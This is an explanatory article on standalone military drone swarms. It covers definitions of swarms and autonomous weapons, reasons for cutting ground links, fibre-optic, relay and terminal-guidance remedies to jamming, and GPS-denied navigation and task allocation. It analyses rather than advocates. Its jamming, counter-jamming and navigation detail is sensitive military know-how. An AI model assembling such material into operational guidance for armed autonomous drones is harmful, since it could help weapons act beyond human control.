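# Standalone drone swarms: military drones that act together without ground control

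## What is a standalone drone swarm?

A standalone drone swarm is a group of drones that, after launch, coordinate with one another and carry out a mission without depending on a ground control station. A ground control station, or ground station, is the equipment and people on the ground who send a drone commands and receive its video and data. Most military drones flying today need one. A standalone swarm can keep working where the radio connection fails, but the people who launched it may then have no way to contact it.

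Writers use "swarm" to mean quite different things, and "standalone" has two senses. An example mission makes the differences easier to see.

### One mission, told twice

Suppose a fire service sends ten drones to look for survivors in a wildfire. *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (Nguyen, Truong and Le, 2026) describes such a search in enough detail to follow each message. A ground station near the fire receives a satellite image, traces the edge of the burning area and lays a grid over it. In the paper's simulation of the January 2025 Eaton fire near Los Angeles, the grid had about 300 cells, each about 450 metres across and containing one point to visit. The station divides the points among the drones based on their locations and remaining energy, then radios each drone its share.

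Each drone plans its own route and searches its cells with ordinary and thermal cameras. It reports its position, battery level, progress and anything it detects throughout the flight. When a new satellite image shows that the fire has spread, the station redraws the grid and sends new assignments. A person at the station can follow the drones on a map. In a typical drone operation, that person can also watch live video and call the drones back.

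In the same search without a ground station, the satellite image, the grid and the division of points have to be on board before take-off, or the drones have to work them out in flight. After launch, the drones receive no new commands and send back no video or position reports, so nobody on the ground knows where they are. If a drone finds a survivor, the rescuers learn of it only when the drone returns. If the fire jumps a road, the drones can detect this only with their own sensors. If a rescue helicopter needs the airspace, the fire service cannot recall the drones.

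The second version has no external link, which is any connection between the swarm and people or computers outside it. The drones can still communicate over an inter-drone link, a connection between members of the swarm by radio, light or another signal. Over this link they can exchange positions and findings, and divide up the cells assigned to a drone that has crashed.

People still have a role in the second version. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguish the commands humans give from the algorithms that distribute tasks within the group and carry them out. Without a station, humans give all their commands before launch. This matters a good deal if the drones carry weapons. Human control of a weapon means the judgement and limits people exercise over its targets, area, duration and effects, before or during its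 use. Without an external link, people can exercise that control only before use.

### Swarm, salvo, light show

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli propose a working definition, which is several robots that coordinate their actions in pursuit of a common goal. Some of the experts they cite would accept two robots as a swarm, and others want at least 40. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, sets the minimum at three. A better test than the number of drones is whether a change in one drone's situation alters what the others do.

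A salvo fails that test because its drones, though launched together, do not adjust to one another in flight. If one is shot down, the rest carry on as before, even if one target now has no drone heading for it and another has five. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a July 2026 commentary by Robert Tollast for the London defence think tank, points out that engineers could fairly easily give the drones in a salvo some automatic responses, such as taking another route or turning back when they meet electronic warfare. But a drone that does this is reacting to its surroundings, and the group is still a salvo unless the other drones change their plans as a result.

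Drone light shows look far more like swarms than salvos do, and the resemblance misleads people. Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation at the 2018 Winter Olympics, and according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli an external computer commanded every one of them. In other shows, each drone follows a path computed in advance. GAO nevertheless treats light displays as a simple use of swarm technology, and lists preprogrammed flight paths among the ways to control a swarm. That usage is defensible, but it makes the word almost no help in predicting what a group will do when something unexpected happens. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli observe that it is hard to tell a swarm from a large group of uncooperative drones without knowing the algorithms behind it, so film of several hundred drones in tight formation is weak evidence of swarming.

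### One operator, many drones

Much of what armed forces and manufacturers now call swarming is one person directing many drones with the help of software. Tollast says "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation best describes current technology, and reserves the term swarming for collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations by themselves. A 2007 forecast put the limit for reliable control by one person at five vehicles, even with perfect automation. Tollast puts the figure today at 100. The operator might use a mission-planning program to send out dozens of long-range drones, which saves much planning time, but the system still depends on a person and a ground station.

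Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, explain what counts as a swarm by imagining a battle between two groups of 500 drones. One operator runs all the Blue drones in scripted formations. Each Blue drone already has a lot of autonomy, since it avoids collisions and picks a nearby enemy for itself. The Red drones keep a shared picture of the battle over short-range connections and divide the targets among themselves, one drone to each, even while the enemy jams their communications with headquarters by drowning out the radio signal. Bates and Quick consider only Red a swarm, and say they have seen no evidence of a true one anywhere.

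Their standard is strict, and Bates has a commercial interest in it as the head of a company that licenses the kind of software they say a swarm requires. They also exclude groups in which the other drones follow a leader, whereas Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list this among the ordinary ways for a swarm to coordinate. The exclusion makes sense for a military engineer, since an enemy who destroys the leader may disable the whole group. It matters much less to someone asking whether people can still intervene, because if the leader is a drone with no connection to the ground, its followers are as unreachable as the drones in a leaderless group. The wider definition is better for that purpose.

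### Three designs, and two meanings of "standalone"

Nguyen and colleagues describe three ways to build a swarm, which differ in where the computing happens. Their drones run language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, but the same three categories would apply to drones that follow simpler rules.

In the standalone design, each drone carries the sensors and computing power to navigate, plan and act, and the drones divide work over their own network. Nguyen and colleagues intend it for places with little or no communications infrastructure, including disaster zones and "adversarial regions". Everything must fit on a small aircraft with a small battery, so the onboard models are much weaker than those a ground station could run. The researchers add that the design needs careful safeguards because it reduces human oversight.

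The edge-enabled design adds a mobile ground station close to the swarm. ("Edge" computing is done near the place of use rather than in a distant data centre.) The station runs full-size models, plans the mission and gives people a screen for supervising the swarm and issuing commands. It also collects logs that investigators can examine afterwards. In the wildfire search, for example, the station finds the fire's boundary, creates the survey points and assigns them, leaving only route planning to the drones.

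The edge/cloud-enabled design also connects the station to remote data centres, which store data, build large maps and let several swarms work together under command from far away. In this design, the small model on the drone can produce a quick answer, which a larger model at the station then checks and corrects if necessary. A swarm that loses its external link therefore loses the larger model's corrections as well as orders from people.

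Nguyen and colleagues tested only the edge-enabled design, and only in simulation, so their results don't show how well the drones would have done alone. Eight drones finished the search in under 25 minutes, compared with more than 30 using a simpler way of assigning survey points. With 12 drones on a moderate-sized fire, the station's planner sometimes added points that didn't exist or left out real ones. The software handled these errors by counting the points and rerunning the planner.

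The standalone design can work without a ground station, but its network also supports mission updates, task allocation and route synchronisation with one. "Standalone" can therefore be used loosely, for a swarm that can carry out its mission without an external link, or strictly, for a swarm that has no external link.

A supplier could honestly call a swarm standalone in the loose sense even if its customers recall it on most flights. But such a swarm can become standalone in the strict sense during a mission. Bates and Quick's Red drones can communicate with headquarters, but the enemy is jamming the link. While the jamming lasts, they are as isolated as drones built without a radio link to headquarters. Anyone assessing a loosely standalone swarm therefore has to ask what it will do when it is cut off.

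### How much depends on the link

Between a drone that a pilot steers by hand and a swarm that nobody can contact lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Dependence on the external link | What people do during the flight | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Fly the drone, identify the target and order the strike | Most drones crash or drift off course |
| Terminal guidance | Fly the drone to the area and choose the target | The attack can continue if the operator has already chosen; otherwise the drone has no target |
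| Supervised group | Set tasks for the group, watch it and step in when needed | The drones can finish the tasks they have, but new assignments stop |
| Link optional (standalone, loose sense) | Send updates or a recall when they have contact | The mission continues |
| No external link (standalone, strict sense) | Nothing | There is no link to lose |

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has chosen. It removes the need for a link during the final approach, when the connection might fail, but the drone still depends on the link for the rest of the flight.

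Most drones in use sit near the top of the table. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. They therefore go too far when they say that every drone relies on a continuous link to a human operator to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. Their more careful claim is that nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, though they think Russia's V2U has come closest.

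A radio-silent swarm could fit more than one of the lower rows, because radio silence means sending no radio signals, and a silent drone may still receive them. A swarm could send nothing for a whole mission and still obey a recall, which would make it standalone only in the loose sense.

The table also leaves out coordination. A salvo flying preset routes may have no external link after launch, which puts it in the bottom row, but it is not a swarm because its members do not coordinate with each other.

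### Flying, coordinating and choosing targets

The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous, because a drone group can be autonomous in flight, in coordination or in its choice of targets, and one doesn't imply the others. Only autonomy in choosing targets makes something an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have not agreed on a definition, and lawyers dispute the details, but two influential definitions are nearly the same on the central point of selecting and attacking targets without further human intervention.

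One comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person activates the weapon, and what its sensors then pick up triggers the strike when it matches a general target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. Autonomy in navigation alone does not qualify, and neither does locking on to a target that someone has defined beforehand. The other is American. DoD (2023), the US Department of Defense, asks in Directive 3000.09 whether the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It classes a weapon that homes in on an operator's chosen target as semi-autonomous. The operator may choose a group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but naming a model of tank and leaving the weapon to find examples does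 not count as choosing. (A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.)

By these definitions, the wildfire drones would not be an autonomous weapon system even if they flew and coordinated for hours with no external link, because they attack nothing. Neither would an unarmed military swarm that maps a coastline. The ICRC does count a landmine, which cannot move or communicate, as an autonomous weapon because whoever or whatever comes near sets it off. The ICRC also includes certain loitering munitions, which are drones with a built-in warhead that can circle before diving on a target. Other loitering munitions wait for an operator to choose the target.

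A swarm with an external link can still count as an autonomous weapon. DoD has a category for supervised autonomous weapons, which can begin an attack without anyone's approval but which an operator can halt. An armed swarm with no link could fall outside the definition if people had picked each specific target before launch and the drones decided only which of them would strike which.

That exception is narrow. If the swarm is to attack a target that nobody chose before launch, such as a vehicle that arrives an hour later, either a person has to approve the target during the flight or the drones have to select it themselves. A swarm with no external link can't get that approval, so its drones would have to select the target.

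## Why would a military do without a ground station?

An armed force that gives up the external link loses live video, the power to recall its drones, and the chance to approve a target that appears during the flight. It might accept these losses because of three problems with the link and three with the operators. An enemy can jam the link, terrain and distance can block it, and a station that transmits gives away its position. Operators are scarce, can steer only one drone each by hand, and need time to decide. Software can take over much of their work while they stay in contact, so the problems with operators are a poor reason to cut the link. The case for a standalone swarm therefore rests mainly on the problems with the link, and those problems have other remedies.

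### When the radio link fails

Pilots of small attack drones use one radio channel to send commands and another to receive video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. As the drone flies towards the enemy, the pilot's signal weakens and the jammer's usually gets stronger, so the connection tends to fail near the target. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War*, an interview from May 2025, the drone commander of Ukraine's Azov brigade says Russian forces learned to jam one control channel and quickly spread the method among their units. Azov moved to another channel, and the Russians learned to jam that too. The share of Azov's radio-controlled drones that reached their targets could fall to 30%.

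The commander blamed overcrowded frequencies as well as jamming. Braszko (2025) notes in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a US Army paper on lessons from the war, that radio-controlled drones interfere with each other when too many fly in one area. Units can reduce the crowding by agreeing on who uses which frequency, but to cope with jamming they need a link that doesn't use radio, or drones that can carry on through the jammed stretch. That stretch may be short, and jamming creates a need for a standalone swarm only if it also covers the place where somebody has to choose the target.

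Terrain is a more predictable obstacle. The signals that carry drone video travel in nearly straight lines, so a drone that drops behind a ridge or enters a building can lose contact. Distance also weakens the signal. In the RUSI commentary, Tollast warns that high-definition video links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres. He adds that newer equipment is extending their range to 10 km and beyond, and that most drone engagements in Ukraine happen well within that range. For most flights, then, terrain and distance are reasons to improve the link rather than to do without a ground station.

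A stronger argument for radio silence is that transmissions can expose the ground station. An enemy can locate a transmitter by taking bearings on it from several places and finding where the lines cross. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, targets the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukraine's drone crews depend on. One antenna may serve many flights, so its loss can ground more than one drone. Crews who transmit nothing after launch avoid this danger, even if their drones are no harder to detect. But crews could also avoid it by controlling drones through a cable, and a distant transmitter could still send a recall order.

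### Too few people, too little time

Tollast writes that Ukraine trained 5,000 drone operators last year, a number he considers small. Each operator also relies on drivers, bomb assemblers, engineers, and specialists in communications and electronic warfare. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute, reports that Ukraine's leaders see drones as a possible answer to the army's shortage of soldiers. Drones will help less with that shortage if each one in the air needs its own pilot and a share of a support team.

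A standalone swarm would need no pilots during the flight, but it would still need most of the support team. Planners would also have to prepare the mission more thoroughly, because nobody could correct the plan after launch. Software that lets one pilot handle ten drones already saves nine pilots and keeps the link to the ground, so removing the last pilot would save only one more.

How many drones one person can handle depends on what the person has to do. Tollast's figure of 100 is what software makes possible today. Groups used in combat are smaller, and Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) describes Ukrainian systems that coordinate three, eight or at most 25 drones. Sending a large group along planned routes takes little attention. But if ten drones find possible targets at once, the operator has ten pictures to examine and must either make some drones wait or look less carefully. That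 puts pressure on commanders to let software choose targets. Even then, the link can stay working, and the operator can keep the power to stop the software.

Speed is another reason to do without a ground station. The radio signal arrives in a fraction of a second, but passing on the picture, identifying the object and getting permission to strike take longer. Oleksandr Pivnenko, who commands Ukraine's National Guard, writes in Ukrinform's *Три хвилини на ціль* ("Three minutes per target", 2026) that the time between finding a target and hitting it is shrinking to a few minutes. His crews have achieved this with human operators. A few minutes may be enough for a parked vehicle, but it would be far too slow for the drone battle that Bates and Quick imagine. Those drones would have to make many decisions on board, though a commander could still want a working link to call them off.

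### What a cable gives and what it costs

The most popular remedy for jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable. The drone carries a spool of hair-thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it. Video and commands travel along the fibre as light, so there is no radio link to jam. Braszko adds that the picture stays clear and arrives with little delay, that the drones can work in tunnels, thick-walled buildings and mountains, and that many can fly in one area without interfering with each other's signals.

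Fibre-optic drones have spread quickly. In September 2026, Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026) that they make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. That figure may not hold for the rest of the front. In January, an official quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) put the share along the whole line of contact at no more than 15%, with large differences between units. The share may be higher on the Russian side. In May, a Ukrainian operator quoted in Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026) estimated that fibre-optic drones accounted for 90% of Russian drone attacks in his area.

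The Azov commander estimated that a fully functional fibre-optic drone had about a 50% chance of reaching and striking its target, which is better than 30% but still means that many fail. Mishandling can tear the fibre, and a drone can cut it with its own propeller. Braszko warns that drones are more likely to snag or break the fibre when they circle objects, and that nobody has a way to reel it back in. A cable removes most of the station's radio signal, but the fibres glint in the light, and several of them leading back to one position can show an observer where the crew is.

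Weight is the main limit on fibre-optic drones. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the spool adds more than a kilogram, and most units fly these drones 15 to 25 km, although some crews go considerably further. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) describes reels of 70, 80 and 100 km on the Russian market. The longest costs about $4,515, while the Azov commander paid about $1,200 in 2025 for a complete drone with a 10 km range. A heavier spool can also make the drone slower and less agile and reduce the explosives it can carry, so an advertised length of 100 km is little evidence of what a drone can usefully attack at that distance.

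Supply is another difficulty. Ukraine's former defence minister said the armed forces had received 352,000 fibre-optic attack drones between July 2025 and January 2026, but soldiers complained of shortages and defective batches. More recently, a Ukrainian defence firm reported a tenfold price rise, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage*.

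A cable does not ease the shortage of pilots. Crews need special training because the trailing line makes the drone harder to control. Cables also work poorly for groups, since drones that fly close together can catch each other's lines. A force that wants many coordinated drones under one operator will need another method.

### Relays, and letting the drone finish

A relay receives a signal and sends it on, which lets the crew reach round a hill or past the normal range of its radio. The Azov commander prefers to place one directly above the target. To search a building, his unit lands a relay drone on the roof and sends a second drone inside, and he says the picture is excellent. Militarnyi reports that Russia may be using some of its decoy drones as relays during long-range raids. Larger drones can also carry small attack drones closer to their targets, and Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of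 fiber-optics and FPVs*, reports a rise in these "motherships".

Relays help more with terrain than with jamming. A nearby relay gives the drone a stronger signal, but the link still uses radio, so an enemy can jam it or shoot down the relay. Each relay is also another aircraft that someone has to launch and position.

Another approach is terminal guidance, which lets a drone continue its attack if the link fails near the end. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, has a basic version. The operator finds a target on the video and locks onto it. Software on the drone then follows that object by its contrast and movement and corrects the flight path. CSIS stresses that the software does not recognise what it is following. It cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, so the operator still has to decide what to hit.

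Drones with terminal guidance are already mass-produced. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone, compared with roughly 400 of the far more expensive Lancet. According to the researchers, terminal guidance avoids a cable's weight and its limits on payload and endurance. A jammer can still break the link before the operator has locked onto a target, so the researchers overstate the system's resistance to jamming when they rate it about equal to a cable's.

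Russian forces seem to have noticed that terminal guidance still leaves drones vulnerable to jamming. In November 2026, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported that they had stepped up their use of Molniyas on fibre-optic cable. These fly up to 30 km, whereas the Molniya-2 can reach 80 km by radio. Giving up more than half the range would make little sense if terminal guidance had already solved the jamming problem, although the cable also leaves no radio signal for defenders to detect.

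### One screen, several drones

Group control addresses the shortage of operators by letting one person manage several drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) describes a system for carrying cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates a route for each drone that avoids collisions with the others. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator sees them all in a single interface, can switch between them with one click, and takes manual control only for the final minutes of flight.

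The Da Vinci Wolves battalion was among the first to use the system regularly, and the ministry says its deliveries doubled within a month. This suggests the system helps, but the evidence is weak because the ministry is promoting the technology and gives neither the number of deliveries nor the number of drones lost. Extra drones or better weather could account for part of the increase.

Flying without GPS does not by itself make the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, although the ministry says it does. The ministry also says that "secure communications" help them navigate, and the operator needs a connection to fly each one at the end. The system removes the need for satellite navigation and for most of the operator's steering, but it keeps the ground station. A broken link would do the most harm in the final minutes, when the drones are likely to be closest to the enemy.

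| Problem | Fibre-optic cable | Relay drones | Terminal guidance | Group control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Solved while the cable holds | Some help from a stronger signal | Solved once a person has chosen the target | Little help |
| Terrain and distance | Works behind hills and indoors, up to the cable's length | Extends the link | Covers a break near the target | Little help |
| Exposed station | Very little radio signal, but visible cables | Crew still transmits | Crew transmits until the target is chosen | Station still transmits |
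| Too few operators | No help; extra training needed | No help | Easier final approach | One operator handles several drones |
| Slow decisions | No help with target approval | No help with target approval | No help with target approval | Less time spent steering |

A military could combine group control with terminal guidance. One operator could then send out a group, approve targets as the drones find them and leave each drone to finish its attack if the link breaks. That would solve much of each problem in the table except the exposed station, and a person would still choose every target.

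### How fast, and towards what?

In *NATO Drones*, an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, Fink and Westlake (2026) argue that the alliance should move quickly towards something like this combination. They say Ukraine is developing coordinated autonomy in combat, while NATO has yet to build it consistently into its doctrine, purchasing and training. In their model, software uses each drone's location, payload and chances of survival to work out which is best placed to continue a mission. The operator confirms the target and decides whether to strike. They report that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024.

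Fink and Westlake acknowledge that they develop these systems, so they have a commercial interest in rapid adoption. The number of missions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it does not separate missions with several cooperating drones from those with one, or show how often the drones had to work without their operators.

Tollast warns that "focusing on collectively intelligent, fully autonomous swarms misses near term gains". These gains include one operator directing many drones, better mission planning and simple automatic responses, all of which are possible now. But he still wants Britain to move quickly, overcome its reluctance to buy drones and take some risks, and he thinks software updates will keep today's purchases useful for years.

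The two articles differ less about what to buy next than their language suggests, since both favour software that lets one operator do much more. They disagree more about whether swarms are already in use. Fink and Westlake say Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems, while Tollast sees no swarming on a meaningful scale on its battlefields. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a swarm.

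Fink and Westlake propose drones that keep working when communications fail, but they also want a person to make the final decision to strike. These aims conflict when a new target appears while the link is down, because the drones must either let it go or attack without approval. Fink and Westlake warn that there may be little chance to correct bad intelligence once communications begin to fail, and that autonomy can make the consequences of bad intelligence arrive faster. That is a good argument for better intelligence before launch, but it does not settle what the drones should do if they find a new target while the link is down.

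### The missions that remain

A standalone swarm has to offer something that cables, relays and satellite links cannot. Cables and relays can keep drones in contact with their operators during much of the fighting near the front, and satellite links can reach further. One reconnaissance version of the Molniya drone reportedly uses Starlink, so drones can sometimes stay in contact even on long flights.

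Not every flight without contact needs a swarm. According to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated in the 1980s by matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground. Such a missile can strike a fixed target alone and without an operator. Several drones on preset routes can do the same as a salvo. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb hit bomber bases deep inside Russia with 117 drones. The drones did not act as a swarm, and Militarnyi attributes the operation's success to 18 months of planning and preparation.

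Coordination is useful when the plan is likely to go wrong in ways nobody can correct from the ground. Suppose 20 drones are sent to attack ten known radar sites and half are shot down on the way. A salvo might leave some sites with no attacker, while a standalone swarm could spread its surviving drones across all ten. People would still have chosen every target before launch. A commander could also make up for the losses by sending more drones, so the swarm's advantage here is partly lower cost.

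A swarm doing reconnaissance out of contact could also make up for lost drones, as in the wildfire search, provided the information is still useful when the surviving drones return. Launching more drones with overlapping search areas would achieve some of the same result.

The case is stronger for targets that move. If a force sends drones to attack mobile missile launchers far behind the front, nobody can give them exact targets in advance because the launchers move, and without a dependable link to the drones, nobody can approve targets later. Single weapons could each search a separate area, and AIN says Ukrainian intelligence has reported Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets. A swarm could search more efficiently and keep several drones from attacking the same vehicle while other vehicles escape.

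The remaining mission is a fast fight against another large group of drones under heavy jamming. For now it exists mainly in scenarios like the one Bates and Quick imagine. Militarnyi judged in August 2026 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet fielded autonomous swarms at scale.

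## How do the drones navigate and coordinate without outside help?

Each drone in a standalone swarm has to work out where it is, where the other drones are, which task to do, and what to do when another drone disappears. Engineers have methods for all four. In a search or survey, a mistake in any of them can leave ground unsearched. Most tests so far have relied on some outside help, such as indoor tracking cameras or a computer on the ground, and none of those described here combined all four abilities in outdoor flight.

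### Adding up movements

Most outdoor drones get their position from satellite navigation, such as GPS. A standalone swarm may do so too, since a drone only has to receive the signal. But a force that expects the enemy to jam its control links should expect it to jam GPS too. Without GPS, a drone has to track its own movements from a known starting position.

Inertial sensors measure how the drone accelerates and turns. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance, so small errors grow quickly. If a sensor reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the drone's estimated position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. This error grows with the square of the time. Inertial sensors work in darkness, smoke and radio jamming, but a small drone can't rely on them alone for long.

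A camera slows this drift. In visual-inertial odometry, software picks out distinctive points in the picture, such as the corner of a roof, and follows them from frame to frame to calculate how the drone has moved. The inertial sensors track its movement between frames. With an ordinary camera, the software has nothing to follow in darkness and finds few distinctive points over water, snow or bare soil. It may also mistake one window for the next in a row of identical ones.

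In *Not Losing Your Way* (D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a drone made its own landmarks by dropping markers or marking walls as it flew. The full method reduced the position error by about 35% in corridor tests, although an external tracking system controlled the flight. Such landmarks would help a drone inspect a tunnel but are hardly practical for searching a forest.

### Checking the drift against a map

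Odometry measures movement since take-off, and its error keeps growing as the drone flies over new ground. To correct the error, the drone can compare its surroundings with a map stored on board before launch. The most direct way is to match the camera view with a satellite photograph, but *SASGeo* (2026) notes that the two can look very different because of altitude, season, light, angle of view or the age of the map.

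One remedy is to match features that last longer than colours and textures. *SASGeo* uses features such as roads, rivers and coastlines, and its software can reject a doubtful match, since a wrong correction may be worse than none. That test used only synthetic data. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) matches the buildings a drone sees to a map of their outlines. However, *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026) warns that in disaster areas both buildings and terrain may have changed since the elevation map was made. An army flying drones over a shelled town would face the same problem.

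A competition at a Bavarian airbase gave map matching a realistic test near the ground. Each drone had to fly a 9 km course through built-up areas, woods and open fields, below 25 metres and without satellite navigation. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. The drone used a laser scanner to find where the height around it changed sharply, such as at the edges of buildings and trees, then looked for the same pattern in a stored height map.

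Several places on the map may resemble the drone's surroundings, so the software keeps many guesses about the drone's position at once. As the drone flies, the software moves every guess by the distance and direction from odometry. It then favours the guesses that match the surroundings well and drops the poor ones. The largest cluster of remaining guesses becomes the estimated position. In one test, the team deliberately started the software with a position 32 metres from the true one, and the error had fallen to about 4 metres by the end of the flight.

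Over eight flights of between 0.5 and 1.4 km, the typical error was 8 to 53 metres with odometry alone and 5 to 13 metres with map matching. Map matching helped most when the drift was large, but made the error slightly worse in two flights where it was already below 10 metres. For the competition flights, the team reconstructed the drone's true path from recorded images and laser scans, so differences of a few metres mean little. In the wildfire search, with its 450-metre cells, an error of 53 metres could leave a strip unsearched at the edge of a cell, while an error of 10 metres would hardly matter.

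On the same flights, the method was weaker over open fields, where the drone had few tall objects to match and had to rely mainly on odometry. Its compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees in places, and the team found compasses unreliable near buildings and reinforced concrete. Other teams tried matching satellite photographs, but this proved highly unreliable so close to the ground. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously.

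The winning drone's longest flight covered less than a sixth of the course, at about walking pace. Batteries and faulty equipment ended several flights, so position error did not limit the distance. But this was a single slow drone that could use its whole computer for its own flight, while a drone in a swarm also has to keep track of the others.

### Keeping track of the others

The simplest way for drones to keep track of one another is to broadcast their positions. But a position accurate enough for a search may be far too inaccurate for avoiding a collision. If two drones' positions are each wrong by 10 metres in opposite directions, the drones misjudge the gap between them by 20 metres. They can avoid this error by measuring their relative positions directly with a camera, radar or laser. A camera could recognise a neighbour by its shape or markings, which may be why Russia's V2U has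 markings painted on its wings.

Once a drone knows where its neighbours are, simple rules can keep the group together. In 1987, Craig Reynolds animated flocks of birds with three rules, which engineers still use:

- Separation: move away from neighbours that are too close.
- Alignment: match the direction and speed of nearby neighbours.
- Cohesion: move towards the middle of the nearby group.

The rules work without a leader and without any drone knowing how many are in the group. Drones following rules of this kind have flown outdoors. In a search, however, the rules keep drones together when the mission needs them to spread out, and they do not determine which drone should search which place.

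Separation alone does not guarantee that drones won't collide. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, uses a stricter rule in simulation. Each drone calculates a line halfway between itself and each neighbour, and stays on its own side with some room to spare. In one experiment, all 720 runs had collisions without this rule and none did with it. Drones overlapped slightly in five of 21,088 runs of Horaira's main system, nearly always in dense crowds. The rule needs only the positions of nearby drones, but it makes the group 14 to 23% slower to form its pattern.

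Horaira's drones still use radio to divide up the work. In *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026) had three palm-sized drones circle a moving ground vehicle, evenly spaced, without sending any messages. Each drone used its distance and direction from the vehicle, the drone ahead and the drone behind. It slowed down if the drone ahead was too close and sped up if the one behind was. Because the measurements were noisy, software combined them with a prediction of how the vehicle and the other drones were moving. When a fourth drone approached as an intruder, the three left the vehicle, surrounded the intruder and closed in.

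The drones estimated the vehicle's position to within about 3.5 cm. Their estimates of the angles between them were typically wrong by 6 to 8 degrees, and occasionally by more than 20. The ideal gap was 120 degrees, but the actual gaps varied between 60 and 180 while the vehicle changed speed. (The paper's three average gaps add up to 394 degrees, but gaps around a circle must total 360, so at least one average must be wrong.) Even so, the drones stayed at least 0.5 metres apart, about three times the distance at which they would touch.

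This is good evidence that drones can coordinate without exchanging messages, but the conditions were easy. The aircraft were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so an indoor tracking system supplied the measurements, and the researchers added artificial noise. They assumed that every drone could see in all directions without obstruction. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.36 metres per second. The researchers cite an earlier proof that the spacing rule still works when drones join or drop out, but they did not remove a drone during the experiment.

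Circling also avoids the hardest part of coordination, which is agreeing on who goes where, because every drone does the same job around the same object. Drones searching an area divided into 300 cells have to reach that agreement.

### Dividing the work

Suppose two drones have to inspect two sites. Drone A is 2 minutes from site 1 and 3 minutes from site 2. Drone B is 4 minutes from site 1 and 9 minutes from site 2.

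| Plan | Drone A | Drone B | Total flying time | Both sites reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest pairing first | Site 1, 2 minutes | Site 2, 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Best plan | Site 2, 3 minutes | Site 1, 4 minutes | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| No contact, each picks the nearest site | Site 1, 2 minutes | Site 1, 4 minutes | 6 minutes | Never; both miss site 2 |

The shortest single flight is A's to site 1. Sending A there saves it one minute but adds five minutes to B's flight, because B must then fly 9 minutes to site 2. If the drones can't receive each other's messages and each picks the nearest site, both fly to site 1 and neither inspects site 2.

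An auction is one way to prevent the duplication. Each drone bids its flying time for a site, and the lowest bid wins. This does not always produce the best plan, because the result can depend on which site is auctioned first. If the drones start with site 1, A wins it and the total flying time is 11 minutes, whereas if they start with site 2, A wins that instead and the total is 7. The drones can correct a poor result afterwards by swapping sites if that would shorten their combined flying time.

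A standalone swarm has no ground station to run the auction, so it needs a method that works without a permanent auctioneer. In a consensus method, each drone keeps a table of the best bid it has received for each site and which drone made it. Neighbouring drones exchange tables, and better bids replace worse ones. The information spreads from drone to drone until the tables match, even if some drones can reach each other only through others.

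Finding the best way to assign drones to sites takes little computing. Ten drones can be paired with ten sites in more than 3.6 million ways, but a standard algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. However, the algorithm requires the position of every drone. Without a ground station to collect the positions in one place, a scattered swarm has to share them by radio and may be working from old reports.

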